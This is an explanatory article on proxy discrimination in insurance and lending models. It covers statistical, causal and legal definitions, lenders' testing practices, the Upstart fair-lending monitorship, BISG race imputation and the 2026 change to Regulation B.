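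Corrected prices can still differ between groups. In the flood example, group 0 pays 9.1% on average and group 1 pays 7.9%, because more of group 0 lives on the flood plain. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a statistical model in which the natural price fails all three of the most popular tests of fairness between groups. The method also doesn't try to correct past injustice. If estate agents had steered group 0 onto the flood plain, the method would still treat the 2 points for flood risk as legitimate.

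A lender could go further and charge 8.5% in both ZIP codes. No one could then infer race from the price, but people in North would be paying for floods in South. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) prove in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* that when insurers sort customers into price classes, they can make the racial mix of those classes only so similar before some customers' prices must depart from their individual risk.

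### Measuring the proxy part of a price

An auditor can use the same idea to check prices that a company already charges. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, treat a price as free of proxy discrimination if it equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the groups' expected losses, with the same weights for everyone. The weights can't be negative or add up to more than 1. The measure is the share of the variance in prices that the best such formula leaves unexplained:

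PD = min Var[price − Σ v(d) × μ(x, d)] / Var[price]

where v(d) is the weight on group d. A score of 0 means no proxy discrimination, and 1 is the maximum.

In the flood example, the race-blind prices differ by 5 points, and the best formula explains 2 of them, leaving 3 unexplained. Variance depends on the square of the difference, so PD is (3/5)² = 0.36. Without the flood risk, expected losses would not vary with ZIP code, and any price that varied with ZIP code would have a PD of 1.

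The limit on the weights stops a lender from passing off an exaggerated response to risk as legitimate. If the lender charged 8 points more in South, the formula could still explain only 2 of them, and PD would rise to about 0.56. But the limit also means that an ordinary percentage mark-up can raise PD. Doubling the corrected prices in the flood example would raise PD from 0 to 0.25, although the prices would still use no information about race. The paper states that multiplying all prices by a positive number leaves PD unchanged, but this is contradicted by its own example, in which raising a price's sensitivity by half increases PD from 1/4 to 4/9. An auditor should therefore apply the measure before the company adds its margin.

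The researchers applied the measure to a real insurance dataset and found substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group. They also used Shapley values to identify the features that contributed most to it. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes a similar finding by the same team for motor insurance, where standard pricing models would charge young members of one minority ethnic group more than they would if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

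Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, split a feature's effect on a race-blind price into a direct effect and a proxy effect. The direct effect is the change in expected loss within each group. The proxy effect is the change in the probability of belonging to a group, multiplied by the difference in expected loss between the groups. In the example, the direct effect is the 2 points for floods. An applicant in South is 60 percentage points more likely to belong to group 0 than one in North, and group 0's expected loss is 5 points higher, so the proxy effect is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points.

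The multiplication shows that a race-blind price discriminates by proxy in this sense only if the features reveal something about race and race helps to predict losses among people with the same features. Adler and colleagues' audit starts from the predictability of race, which establishes only the first condition. Abootalebi and colleagues found weak but detectable proxy effects of gender in two insurance datasets.

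### Exempt features and shared information

Another approach is to decide in advance which features a lender may use even if they reveal race. Yeom and colleagues call these features exempt and compare the exemption to the legal defence of business necessity. They adapted their search for proxies in linear models to ignore those that arise from an exempt input. In one of their two datasets, exempting a single input left only much weaker proxies, so if using that input was legitimate, much of the model's use of racial information was too.

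Outside linear models, researchers can use partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two variables contain about a third into four parts. Here, the two variables are a lender's decision and an exempt feature, such as income, and the third is race.

- Shared information is available from either source.
- Each source's unique information is available only from that source (this makes two parts).
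- Synergistic information is available only from the two together, just as reading a coded message takes both the message and the key.

Dutta and colleagues use this to divide discrimination into exempt and non-exempt parts. Information that a decision reveals about race is exempt if income reveals it too, and non-exempt otherwise.

Suppose 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have high incomes, and a lender approves exactly those people. Its decisions contain 0.278 bits of information about race, all of it shared with income, so the non-exempt part is zero. In another city, income is unrelated to race, and a second lender approves everyone in North, where 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live, and no one in South. Each group's approval rate is the same as under the first lender, so the decisions again contain 0.278 bits about race, but none of this information is shared with income, so all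 of it is non-exempt.

Real cases fall between these extremes, and researchers disagree about how to measure unique information. Ordinary mutual information gives three quantities: the information about race in the decision, in income, and in the two together. These aren't enough to determine all four parts, so an additional definition is needed, and researchers have proposed several.

In the definition that Khodadadian and colleagues use, unique information is the least that the decision could add about race once income is known. The definition allows any relationship between the decision and income, as long as each keeps its actual relationship to race. Suppose ZIP code and income both have an 80–20 split by race but are otherwise unrelated, and the lender approves by ZIP code. The definition allows the case where everyone with a high income lives in North and everyone else in South, and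 in that case the decision would add no information about race beyond income. The unique information is therefore zero, and all 0.278 bits are exempt.

The argument for this definition is that a lender who looked only at income could have approved each group at the same rate as this lender did. But this lender didn't look at income. Only 68% of applicants have the income that the definition would pair with their ZIP code, so the lender refuses many people in South with high incomes. In the actual data, the decision provides 0.182 bits of information about race beyond what income provides. The definition classes all of this information as synergistic, so none of it counts as non-exempt.

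Leaving out synergy can also hide deliberate discrimination. In Datta and colleagues' example of disguised redlining, the bank approves interested applicants in White ZIP codes and uninterested ones in Black ZIP codes. Race can't be inferred from the decision alone, so the decision's unique information about race is zero under any definition. But anyone who knows both the decision and whether the applicant was interested can work out the applicant's race, so the information is all synergistic and amounts to one full bit.

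### Causal definitions

Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) use a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to separate acceptable influences of race from discriminatory ones. A resolving variable is one that race affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. If race affects a lender's decision through a chain of causes that doesn't pass through a resolving variable, the decision involves unresolved discrimination. A proxy is a variable that race affects and that should not influence the decision. To test for proxy discrimination, the auditor works out whether setting the proxy to a different value, and letting the variables it affects change in response, would change the distribution of decisions.

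Suppose race affects income, and income affects a lender's decision. If income is a resolving variable, this path is acceptable. Race might also affect the decision through ZIP code, and that path is unresolved unless ZIP code is a resolving variable too. The strength of this approach is that its verdict depends on how a disparity arises. Yeom and colleagues, by contrast, treat any association with race as suspect, whatever its cause, unless it comes from the exempt input.

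The auditor has to know the graph, and data alone often can't reveal it. High earners may choose to live in North, or North's schools may help people earn more. Both explanations produce the same correlation between income and ZIP code. But under the second, segregation affects the decision partly through income, and calling income a resolving variable would treat that part of the effect as legitimate. The auditor must also either assume that no unrecorded cause, such as inherited wealth, affects several variables or include that cause in the graph.

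Race is hard to represent in a causal graph. Khodadadian and colleagues assume that anything that causes a protected attribute must also be protected, so if the graph includes a mother's race as a cause of her child's, both need protection. They also assume that race affects the outcome only through the listed features. This rules out, for example, a loan officer treating Black borrowers more harshly when they fall behind, which makes default more likely.

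Discrimination-free pricing also has a causal interpretation. If race affects both where people live and how much the lender loses on them, averaging over the overall group shares is a standard way to isolate the effect of location itself. Lindholm and colleagues say that their definition doesn't depend on this interpretation, so an insurer can use it without a causal graph. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes work by Araiza Iturria and colleagues that builds on the causal version. Their work separates the influence of a protected attribute along different causal paths, so that an insurer could remove the influence along some paths and keep it along others.

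### Correlation, causes and intent

The legal and philosophical dispute is about which connection between a feature and a protected attribute makes using the feature wrongful. Tschantz's 2022 survey sorts definitions of proxy discrimination by whether they rely on statistical dependence, causal effects or intentions. The same use of a feature can count as proxy discrimination under one definition but not under another.

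In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, the law professor Swisher argues for using correlation. The law would presume proxy discrimination whenever the mutual information between a system's output and a protected attribute exceeded a ceiling, such as 0.1 bits. In Swisher's example, a hiring model with the same selection rates as the hypothetical lender, the mutual information is 0.278 bits, which is over the ceiling. A plaintiff wouldn't have to identify the feature responsible or prove intent. The company would have to show that it has a compelling interest in exceeding the ceiling and that no less discriminatory design exists. This burden is reasonable because the company has the data and the plaintiff usually doesn't.

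But for a yes/no decision, this test measures unequal outcomes, not the use of a proxy. It would equally flag the lender who approves by income and the one who approves by ZIP code, and leave any difference between them to the justification stage. It would miss the disguised redlining. A ceiling of 0.1 bits is also lenient. With groups of equal size, a company could approve 68% of one and 32% of the other and stay just under the ceiling, although the ratio of the two approval rates, 0.47, is far below the 80% rule's cut-off.

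Weerts and colleagues (2024) consider a narrower category in European Union law, criteria that are inherently discriminatory because they are inseparable from a protected attribute, as pregnancy is from sex. Using one counts as direct discrimination, which the law generally doesn't allow even for a good business reason. They propose two requirements for algorithms. The feature or combination of features must be able to stand in for the attribute, and the system must actually use it that way. Income would fail the first requirement, since people of every race have high and low incomes. A complex proxy that identified race almost perfectly might meet it.

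US constitutional law requires discriminatory intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. This view protects people from being condemned for correlations they didn't seek. But Hellman points out that, under this view, a machine-learning system would almost never count as using a proxy, because it has no intentions and its developers rarely tell it to discriminate.

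The other accounts also miss cases that seem obvious. Under Prince and Schwarcz's strict test, ZIP code isn't a proxy for race in lending, because it also tracks wealth and income and would still predict repayment if the lender knew everyone's race. Under historical accounts, it can count as a proxy because past discrimination explains its connection to race. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson even argues that a proxy need not correlate with the protected attribute today, as long as a chain of causes that began with discrimination explains which people it picks out. But a historical account probably excludes the Facebook group, since people with a genetic disease might seek each other's support even in a society that had never mistreated them.

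Hellman thinks no such example can settle the dispute, because "proxy" has several legitimate meanings. For Hellman, the important question is when the law should treat a feature as if it were the protected attribute. Using such a feature wouldn't automatically be wrong, but the lender would need as strong a justification as for using race itself.

Whether using a proxy counts as discrimination depends partly on what discrimination is. Suppose an employer sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring, but unconsciously rates a Black candidate as less qualified and hires a White one. If discrimination means acting for a racial reason, the employer didn't discriminate, and only deliberately chosen proxies count as discriminatory. If it means that race caused the worse treatment, the employer did discriminate, and an algorithm can too. Hellman prefers the causal view, which doesn't rule out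 the statistical, historical or intentional accounts.

The answer also depends on why the law protects some attributes and not others. In Hellman's view, treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them, so a feature is a proxy in the relevant sense if using it conveys a similar message. By this standard, an algorithm that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex, but a college that prefers applicants whose parents have no degree is not using a proxy for race, even if it adopted the policy to admit more Black and Latino students. A July 2025 memorandum from the US Attorney General, by contrast, treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if an institution uses them intending to favour a protected group.

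Hellman treats ZIP code as a less clear-cut case. It is a very different trait from race, but people associate refusing loans by neighbourhood with redlining, which gives the practice a racial meaning it might not otherwise have. An auditor can't measure that meaning from a lender's data.

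## How lenders test for proxies and what their tests miss

US lenders have to decide which features to use without a settled definition of a proxy. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how lenders make these decisions. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for preventing discrimination, which companies in other industries don't always have. The sample didn't include small lenders or state regulators, and the interviews took place before the 2026 change to federal lending rules.

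### Reviewing features and outcomes

Lenders look hardest at models that approve or price loans. Staff first read the list of features, remove protected attributes and obvious proxies, and check that each remaining feature has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They then check whether any feature is, in one lawyer's words, "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Many lenders sort features into coloured lists. A model can't use red features, yellow features need further analysis, and green features have a clear and defensible link to credit.

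Regulators have never said how high a correlation must be for a feature to count as yellow or red, and interviewees complained about the lack of guidance. A correlation screen also misses complex proxies. It would pass A and B, the two yes/no features that together identify everyone's race but are each uncorrelated with it.

For the riskiest models, lenders also compare outcomes between groups, often using the ratio of approval rates from the 80% rule. One lender compared a model's predicted default rates with each group's past default rates, and treated the model as low-risk if it didn't widen the gap between groups. That comparison can't detect a proxy, because a model that used only race, and gave each applicant the past default rate of their group, would pass. Another lender often didn't test models that used only ordinary credit data, partly because its staff weren't sure what they would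 change.

### Dropping one feature at a time

If a model's outcomes are too unequal, the lender looks for a less discriminatory version. Most interviewees relied on drop-one analysis, in which they retrain the model once for each feature, leaving that feature out, and check whether the gap narrows without too much loss of accuracy. One engineer called this "an old school method" that no longer works.

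The main problem is that other features usually carry the same information. Suppose a lender has two racial groups of equal size and five yes/no features. Each feature matches race for 80% of the people in each group, and their mismatches are independent. A predictor that goes with the majority of the features, and guesses if there is a tie, would have these balanced error rates:

| Features left in the model | Lowest possible BER |
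|---|---|
| 5 | 0.058 |
| 4 or 3 | 0.104 |
| 2 or 1 | 0.200 |

If the lender drops one feature, race can still be predicted correctly for 90% of people from the rest. The lender would have to drop three features before race became as hard to predict as it is from a single feature.

The analysis fails in a different way when two features are almost copies of each other. Dropping either one changes neither the accuracy nor the approval gap, because the retrained model uses the other. Neither feature would appear to contribute to the gap, although dropping both might close it. The two education columns in the Adult data overlap in this way.

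Dropping a feature also removes its legitimate information, such as what a ZIP code reveals about flood risk.

Some lenders search more widely for a fairer model. A few interviewees described training thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Other lenders accept no loss of performance, and one vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

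Many lenders also keep race data, and even the results of fairness tests, away from the people who build the models. They fear that using race to design a model would count as disparate treatment. One engineer said that model builders were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its builders an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can run it, because they could work out demographic information from enough runs.

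### An audit of Upstart's lending model

Lenders rarely publish their tests, but one detailed example comes from Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to assess and price personal loans. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage people who attended colleges with mostly minority students. The groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

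Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and started grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It had also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group, had the same average as other colleges. If a minority-serving college's graduates earned 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treated the college as 10% above average overall. This adjustment is a simple form of obscuring that keeps the order of colleges within each category and doesn't require knowing any applicant's race.

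The monitor's proxy test used the same principle as Adler and colleagues' audit. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes how the monitor tried to predict applicants' race and national origin from all the model's inputs together. It measured success with the F1 score, which combines how often a predictor is right when it assigns someone to a group with the share of the group's members it finds. Random guessing in proportion to group sizes scored 0.434, compared with 0.480 for a random forest and 0.495 for a logistic regression. The monitor concluded that the inputs were not strong predictors of race or national origin.

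However, the score probably gives little weight to small groups. If a predictor assigns labels at random in proportion to group sizes, its F1 for each group equals that group's share of applicants. The shares add up to 1, so a simple average over six groups would be 0.167, not 0.434. No other number of groups would give 0.434 either, so larger groups must count for more. The inputs could therefore predict a small group fairly well without raising the score much. A balanced error rate would have avoided this.

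Weak prediction also doesn't rule out unequal outcomes, since even a BER of 0.45 allows a gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates. The monitor did find that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for White applicants.

No single input stood out as a predictor of race. But many inputs were near-duplicates, so the monitor worried that one could look unimportant because another carried the same information. It therefore combined the inputs into principal components, which are weighted sums that are uncorrelated with one another. It kept enough components to account for more than 95% of the variation in the data, then removed the best predictors of race until the rest did no better than random labels. This took about 200 components.

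The monitor saw this as a sign that even the strongest components predicted race only weakly. But it also means that any racial information was spread across many combinations of inputs, so drop-one analysis would have removed little of it.

If an input had stood out, the monitor planned to train Upstart's model separately on White and non-White applicants, with and without that input. An input that improved neither model would probably be useful because it reveals race. This is a good test for what lenders call a close proxy, a feature that is predictive solely or largely because it correlates with a protected attribute.

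The monitor warned that its method couldn't show whether Upstart's model internally combined harmless inputs into a proxy. The random forest can also combine inputs, so its low score is some evidence against a strong proxy made from several inputs, but it doesn't show which combinations Upstart's model uses.

The monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no quantitative evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. The inputs did predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that their value to the model came mainly from age. Age also had the most reliable labels, because applicants give their date of birth, while the monitor had only estimates of race. This makes the result for race less reassuring, but it doesn't prove that poor labels hid a proxy for race, because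 credit files reveal age anyway, for example through the length of a person's credit history.

The monitor also believed it had found an alternative model that would probably have been viable and caused smaller disparities for Black applicants. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its standard for judging alternatives, which was to accept a model if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart argued that this standard would make its models unacceptably less accurate.

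### Looking for values that single out a group

Sharma proposes a more systematic screen called the distributional proxy test. Upstart, which employs Sharma, funded the work and has patent applications pending on the methods. The paper doesn't say whether Upstart uses the methods.

The test divides a feature's values into regions. For a categorical feature, each category is a region, and for a numerical one, the regions might be ten bands with equal numbers of people. The test flags the feature if, in any region, the share of people who belong to the group is at least T, where

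T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here, π is the group's share of all applicants. B is a Bayes factor, the number by which being in the region multiplies the odds of belonging to the group. If a group makes up 20% of applicants, the odds of belonging to it are 1 to 4, or 0.25. With B set to 19, the odds in a flagged region must be at least 4.75, so the group's share of applicants there must be at least 4.75 / 5.75, or 0.826.

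| Group's share of applicants | Threshold with B = 19 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.370 |
| 20% | 0.826 |
| 50% | 0.950 |
| 80% | 0.987 |

The threshold varies so that the test requires equally strong evidence for every group. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would require a Bayes factor of 614 for a group that makes up 3% of applicants, but only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%.

Sharma used simulated features to compare the test with mutual information, for a group that made up 20% of the population. The table shows the features with the strongest links to the group.

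| Feature | Largest share in any region | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Membership rises gradually with the feature | 0.95 | 0.315 |
| Members concentrated in one band | 0.91 | 0.147 |
| Yes/no feature, "yes" for 1% of people | 0.92 | 0.014 |

Mutual information is averaged over everyone, so a value that only 1% of people have barely affects it. The balanced error rate (BER) has the same weakness, since the best possible BER for the rare feature is about 0.476. A screen based on averages would therefore probably miss the effect of refusing everyone with the rare value. A lender that did this would refuse only about 5% of the group, but almost everyone it refused would belong to the group.

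On the Adult data, the test flagged other proxies besides "husband" and "wife". Working in a private household was a proxy for being female (94% of the 242 people who did were women), and birth in Jamaica or Haiti was a proxy for being Black. Birth in any of nine countries and territories was a proxy for being Asian or Pacific Islander, including the Philippines, where 95% of those born there were in that group. Mutual information ranked birth in the United States above all nine, because being born there is good evidence that someone is *not* in that group. Sharma's results would be more useful to a lender that wants to know which values identify members.

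A flagged value isn't always a reliable sign of a person's group. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the race category "other", although only 20% of the people born there were in that category. That is still far above the category's share of the whole dataset, less than 1%.

The choice of B can determine whether a feature passes. In the hypothetical lender's segregated city, 80% of the people in South belong to group 0, compared with 50% overall. The Bayes factor is only 4, so ZIP code would pass with B set to 19, even though it produces a 60-point gap in approval rates. With B set to 3, the threshold would be 0.75 and ZIP code would fail. Sharma leaves the choice to the lender and suggests using features that people already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. This is practical, but it makes existing practice part of the standard.

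### Adjusting a feature instead of removing it

Sharma also offers a way to keep part of a flagged feature's predictive value. A second model calculates a correction from the applicant's other features and adds it to the flagged feature. It is trained to reduce the group's largest share in any region while keeping the corrections small. It needs race data for training but not for new applicants.

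Sharma tested this on 2018 census data from California, using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. With B set to 3, the test flagged education because people without a high school diploma were disproportionately likely to be in the category "some other race". Removing education lowered the model's AUC by about 0.01. One version of the adjustment cut the group's largest share from 0.294 to 0.161 and kept 77% of the AUC that removal would have lost. Adding enough random noise to reduce the share by a similar amount eliminated all of education's predictive value.

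But the adjustment doesn't remove any information from the data as a whole. The correction depends only on the other features, which are also inputs to the lender's model, so a flexible enough model could learn the correction and undo it to recover the original education level exactly. The adjusted feature passes a test of single features even though the full set of features reveals as much about race as before. The obscuring procedure is different because the change it makes for each person depends on their race, which isn't an input to the lender's model.

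Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only simple proxies, and expects lenders to manage the risk of complex ones by testing for disparate impact.

### Testing without knowing anyone's race

Mortgage applicants can disclose their race, but other lenders generally don't have this information. They impute it instead, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This combines how common a surname is in each group with where the groups live:

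P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 0 and the other 40% to group 1. The applicant lives in South, where 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live. Multiplying the surname and location shares gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for group 0 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for group 1. The probability that the applicant belongs to group 0 is therefore 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%.

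A lender can assign each person to a group if the probability is high enough, or count them partly in each group. Upstart's monitor did the latter, so someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White counted half toward each group. The monitor didn't test for disparate impact on Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. Black and colleagues found that regulators' acceptance of BISG gave lenders a reason not to ask borrowers about their race. Lenders have no comparable method for attributes such as disability.

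Errors in imputed race make proxies look weaker than they are. Let p be the true share of a group among people with a certain feature value. If the imputation gives members of the group an average probability of μ₁ and everyone else an average of μ₀, the expected estimate of the share is

pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀

In Sharma's example, half of all applicants belong to the group, μ₁ is 0.9 and μ₀ is 0.1. If the true share is 0.95, the estimate is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The imputation pulls the estimate towards the overall average of 0.5, so a real proxy falls below the threshold of 0.95. Sharma therefore recommends lowering the threshold to 0.86. To do this, the lender must measure μ₁ and μ₀ on a sample of people whose race it knows.

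The correction also assumes that, within each group, the imputed probabilities don't vary with the feature under test. ZIP code breaks this assumption because the imputation uses people's addresses. Suppose surnames are uninformative in the segregated city, and the lender assigns everyone in South to group 0 and everyone in North to group 1. ZIP code would then predict imputed race with a BER of 0, although its BER for actual race is 0.20.

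The result could be wrong even if the lender used probabilities. Suppose the lender attracts equal numbers of applicants from each group in both ZIP codes. BISG would still estimate that South's applicants were mostly from group 0, because it relies on who lives there, not who applies. The test would flag ZIP code even though ZIP code didn't predict these applicants' race. To test an address or anything closely tied to it, such as a bank branch, a lender needs race data from another source.

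### What the 2026 rule changed

Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Since 1977, the regulation had recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". In April 2026, the CFPB removed the test from the regulation and added a statement that the Act doesn't recognize it. The change took effect on July 21, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

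The CFPB argues that Congress allows disparate impact claims by referring to the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act does this by making it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, while ECOA only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other attributes. Opponents reply that a Senate committee told courts to follow *Griggs* in a 1976 report, and that the Supreme Court allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending, which also doesn't refer to consequences. The CFPB answers that the section's exemption for appraisers would be pointless unless the section covered disparate impact, and that ECOA has nothing similar.

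Courts will ultimately decide whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. By the CFPB's own account, two federal appeals courts have found, with little discussion, that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026) predicted that consumer groups would soon challenge the rule.

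Using a proxy can still be illegal under the new rule, but the definition is narrower. The CFPB's new official comment, quoted in NCLC's strongly critical *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), covers proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected attribute. Upstart's monitor had taken the broader view that using a feature that functions as a close proxy is generally disparate treatment, even without hostility towards the group.

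Enforcement has changed as well. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer uses disparate impact and looks for direct evidence of intent, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has dropped disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair lending exams, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). These changes may matter more than the wording of the regulation, because Black and colleagues' interviewees said that exams, much more than lawsuits, were the reason their employers tested models at all.

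Other laws still give lenders reasons to test. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the rule doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act or state law. Mortgage lenders therefore still face disparate impact claims, as do other lenders in states that allow them. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep imputing race to check their own compliance.

European Union law both requires and restricts testing. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their developers to examine the data for bias. EU data protection law generally forbids processing data that reveal a person's race. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough.

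For US loans that only ECOA covers, such as most car loans, the rule makes proxy tests more relevant, because if disparate treatment is the only violation, whether a model uses a proxy matters more than whether its outcomes are unequal. But it also makes the tests less decisive, because a statistical test can't establish intent. A lender that kept a flagged feature could say it did so because the feature predicts repayment, and despite its link with race. A plaintiff's case would be stronger if the lender's own tests had shown that the feature's predictive value came almost entirely from revealing race. That gives lenders a reason not to run such tests, and one lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing when the law doesn't require it could increase a company's legal risk.

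The biggest gap in lenders' tests is complex proxies, which tests of single features don't detect. Nobody chooses these proxies, so intent is especially hard to prove. Swisher describes a similar problem in employment. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. A court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but his disparate impact claims were still pending when Swisher wrote. The CFPB reads ECOA as giving no disparate impact claim to a borrower with the same complaint about a car loan.
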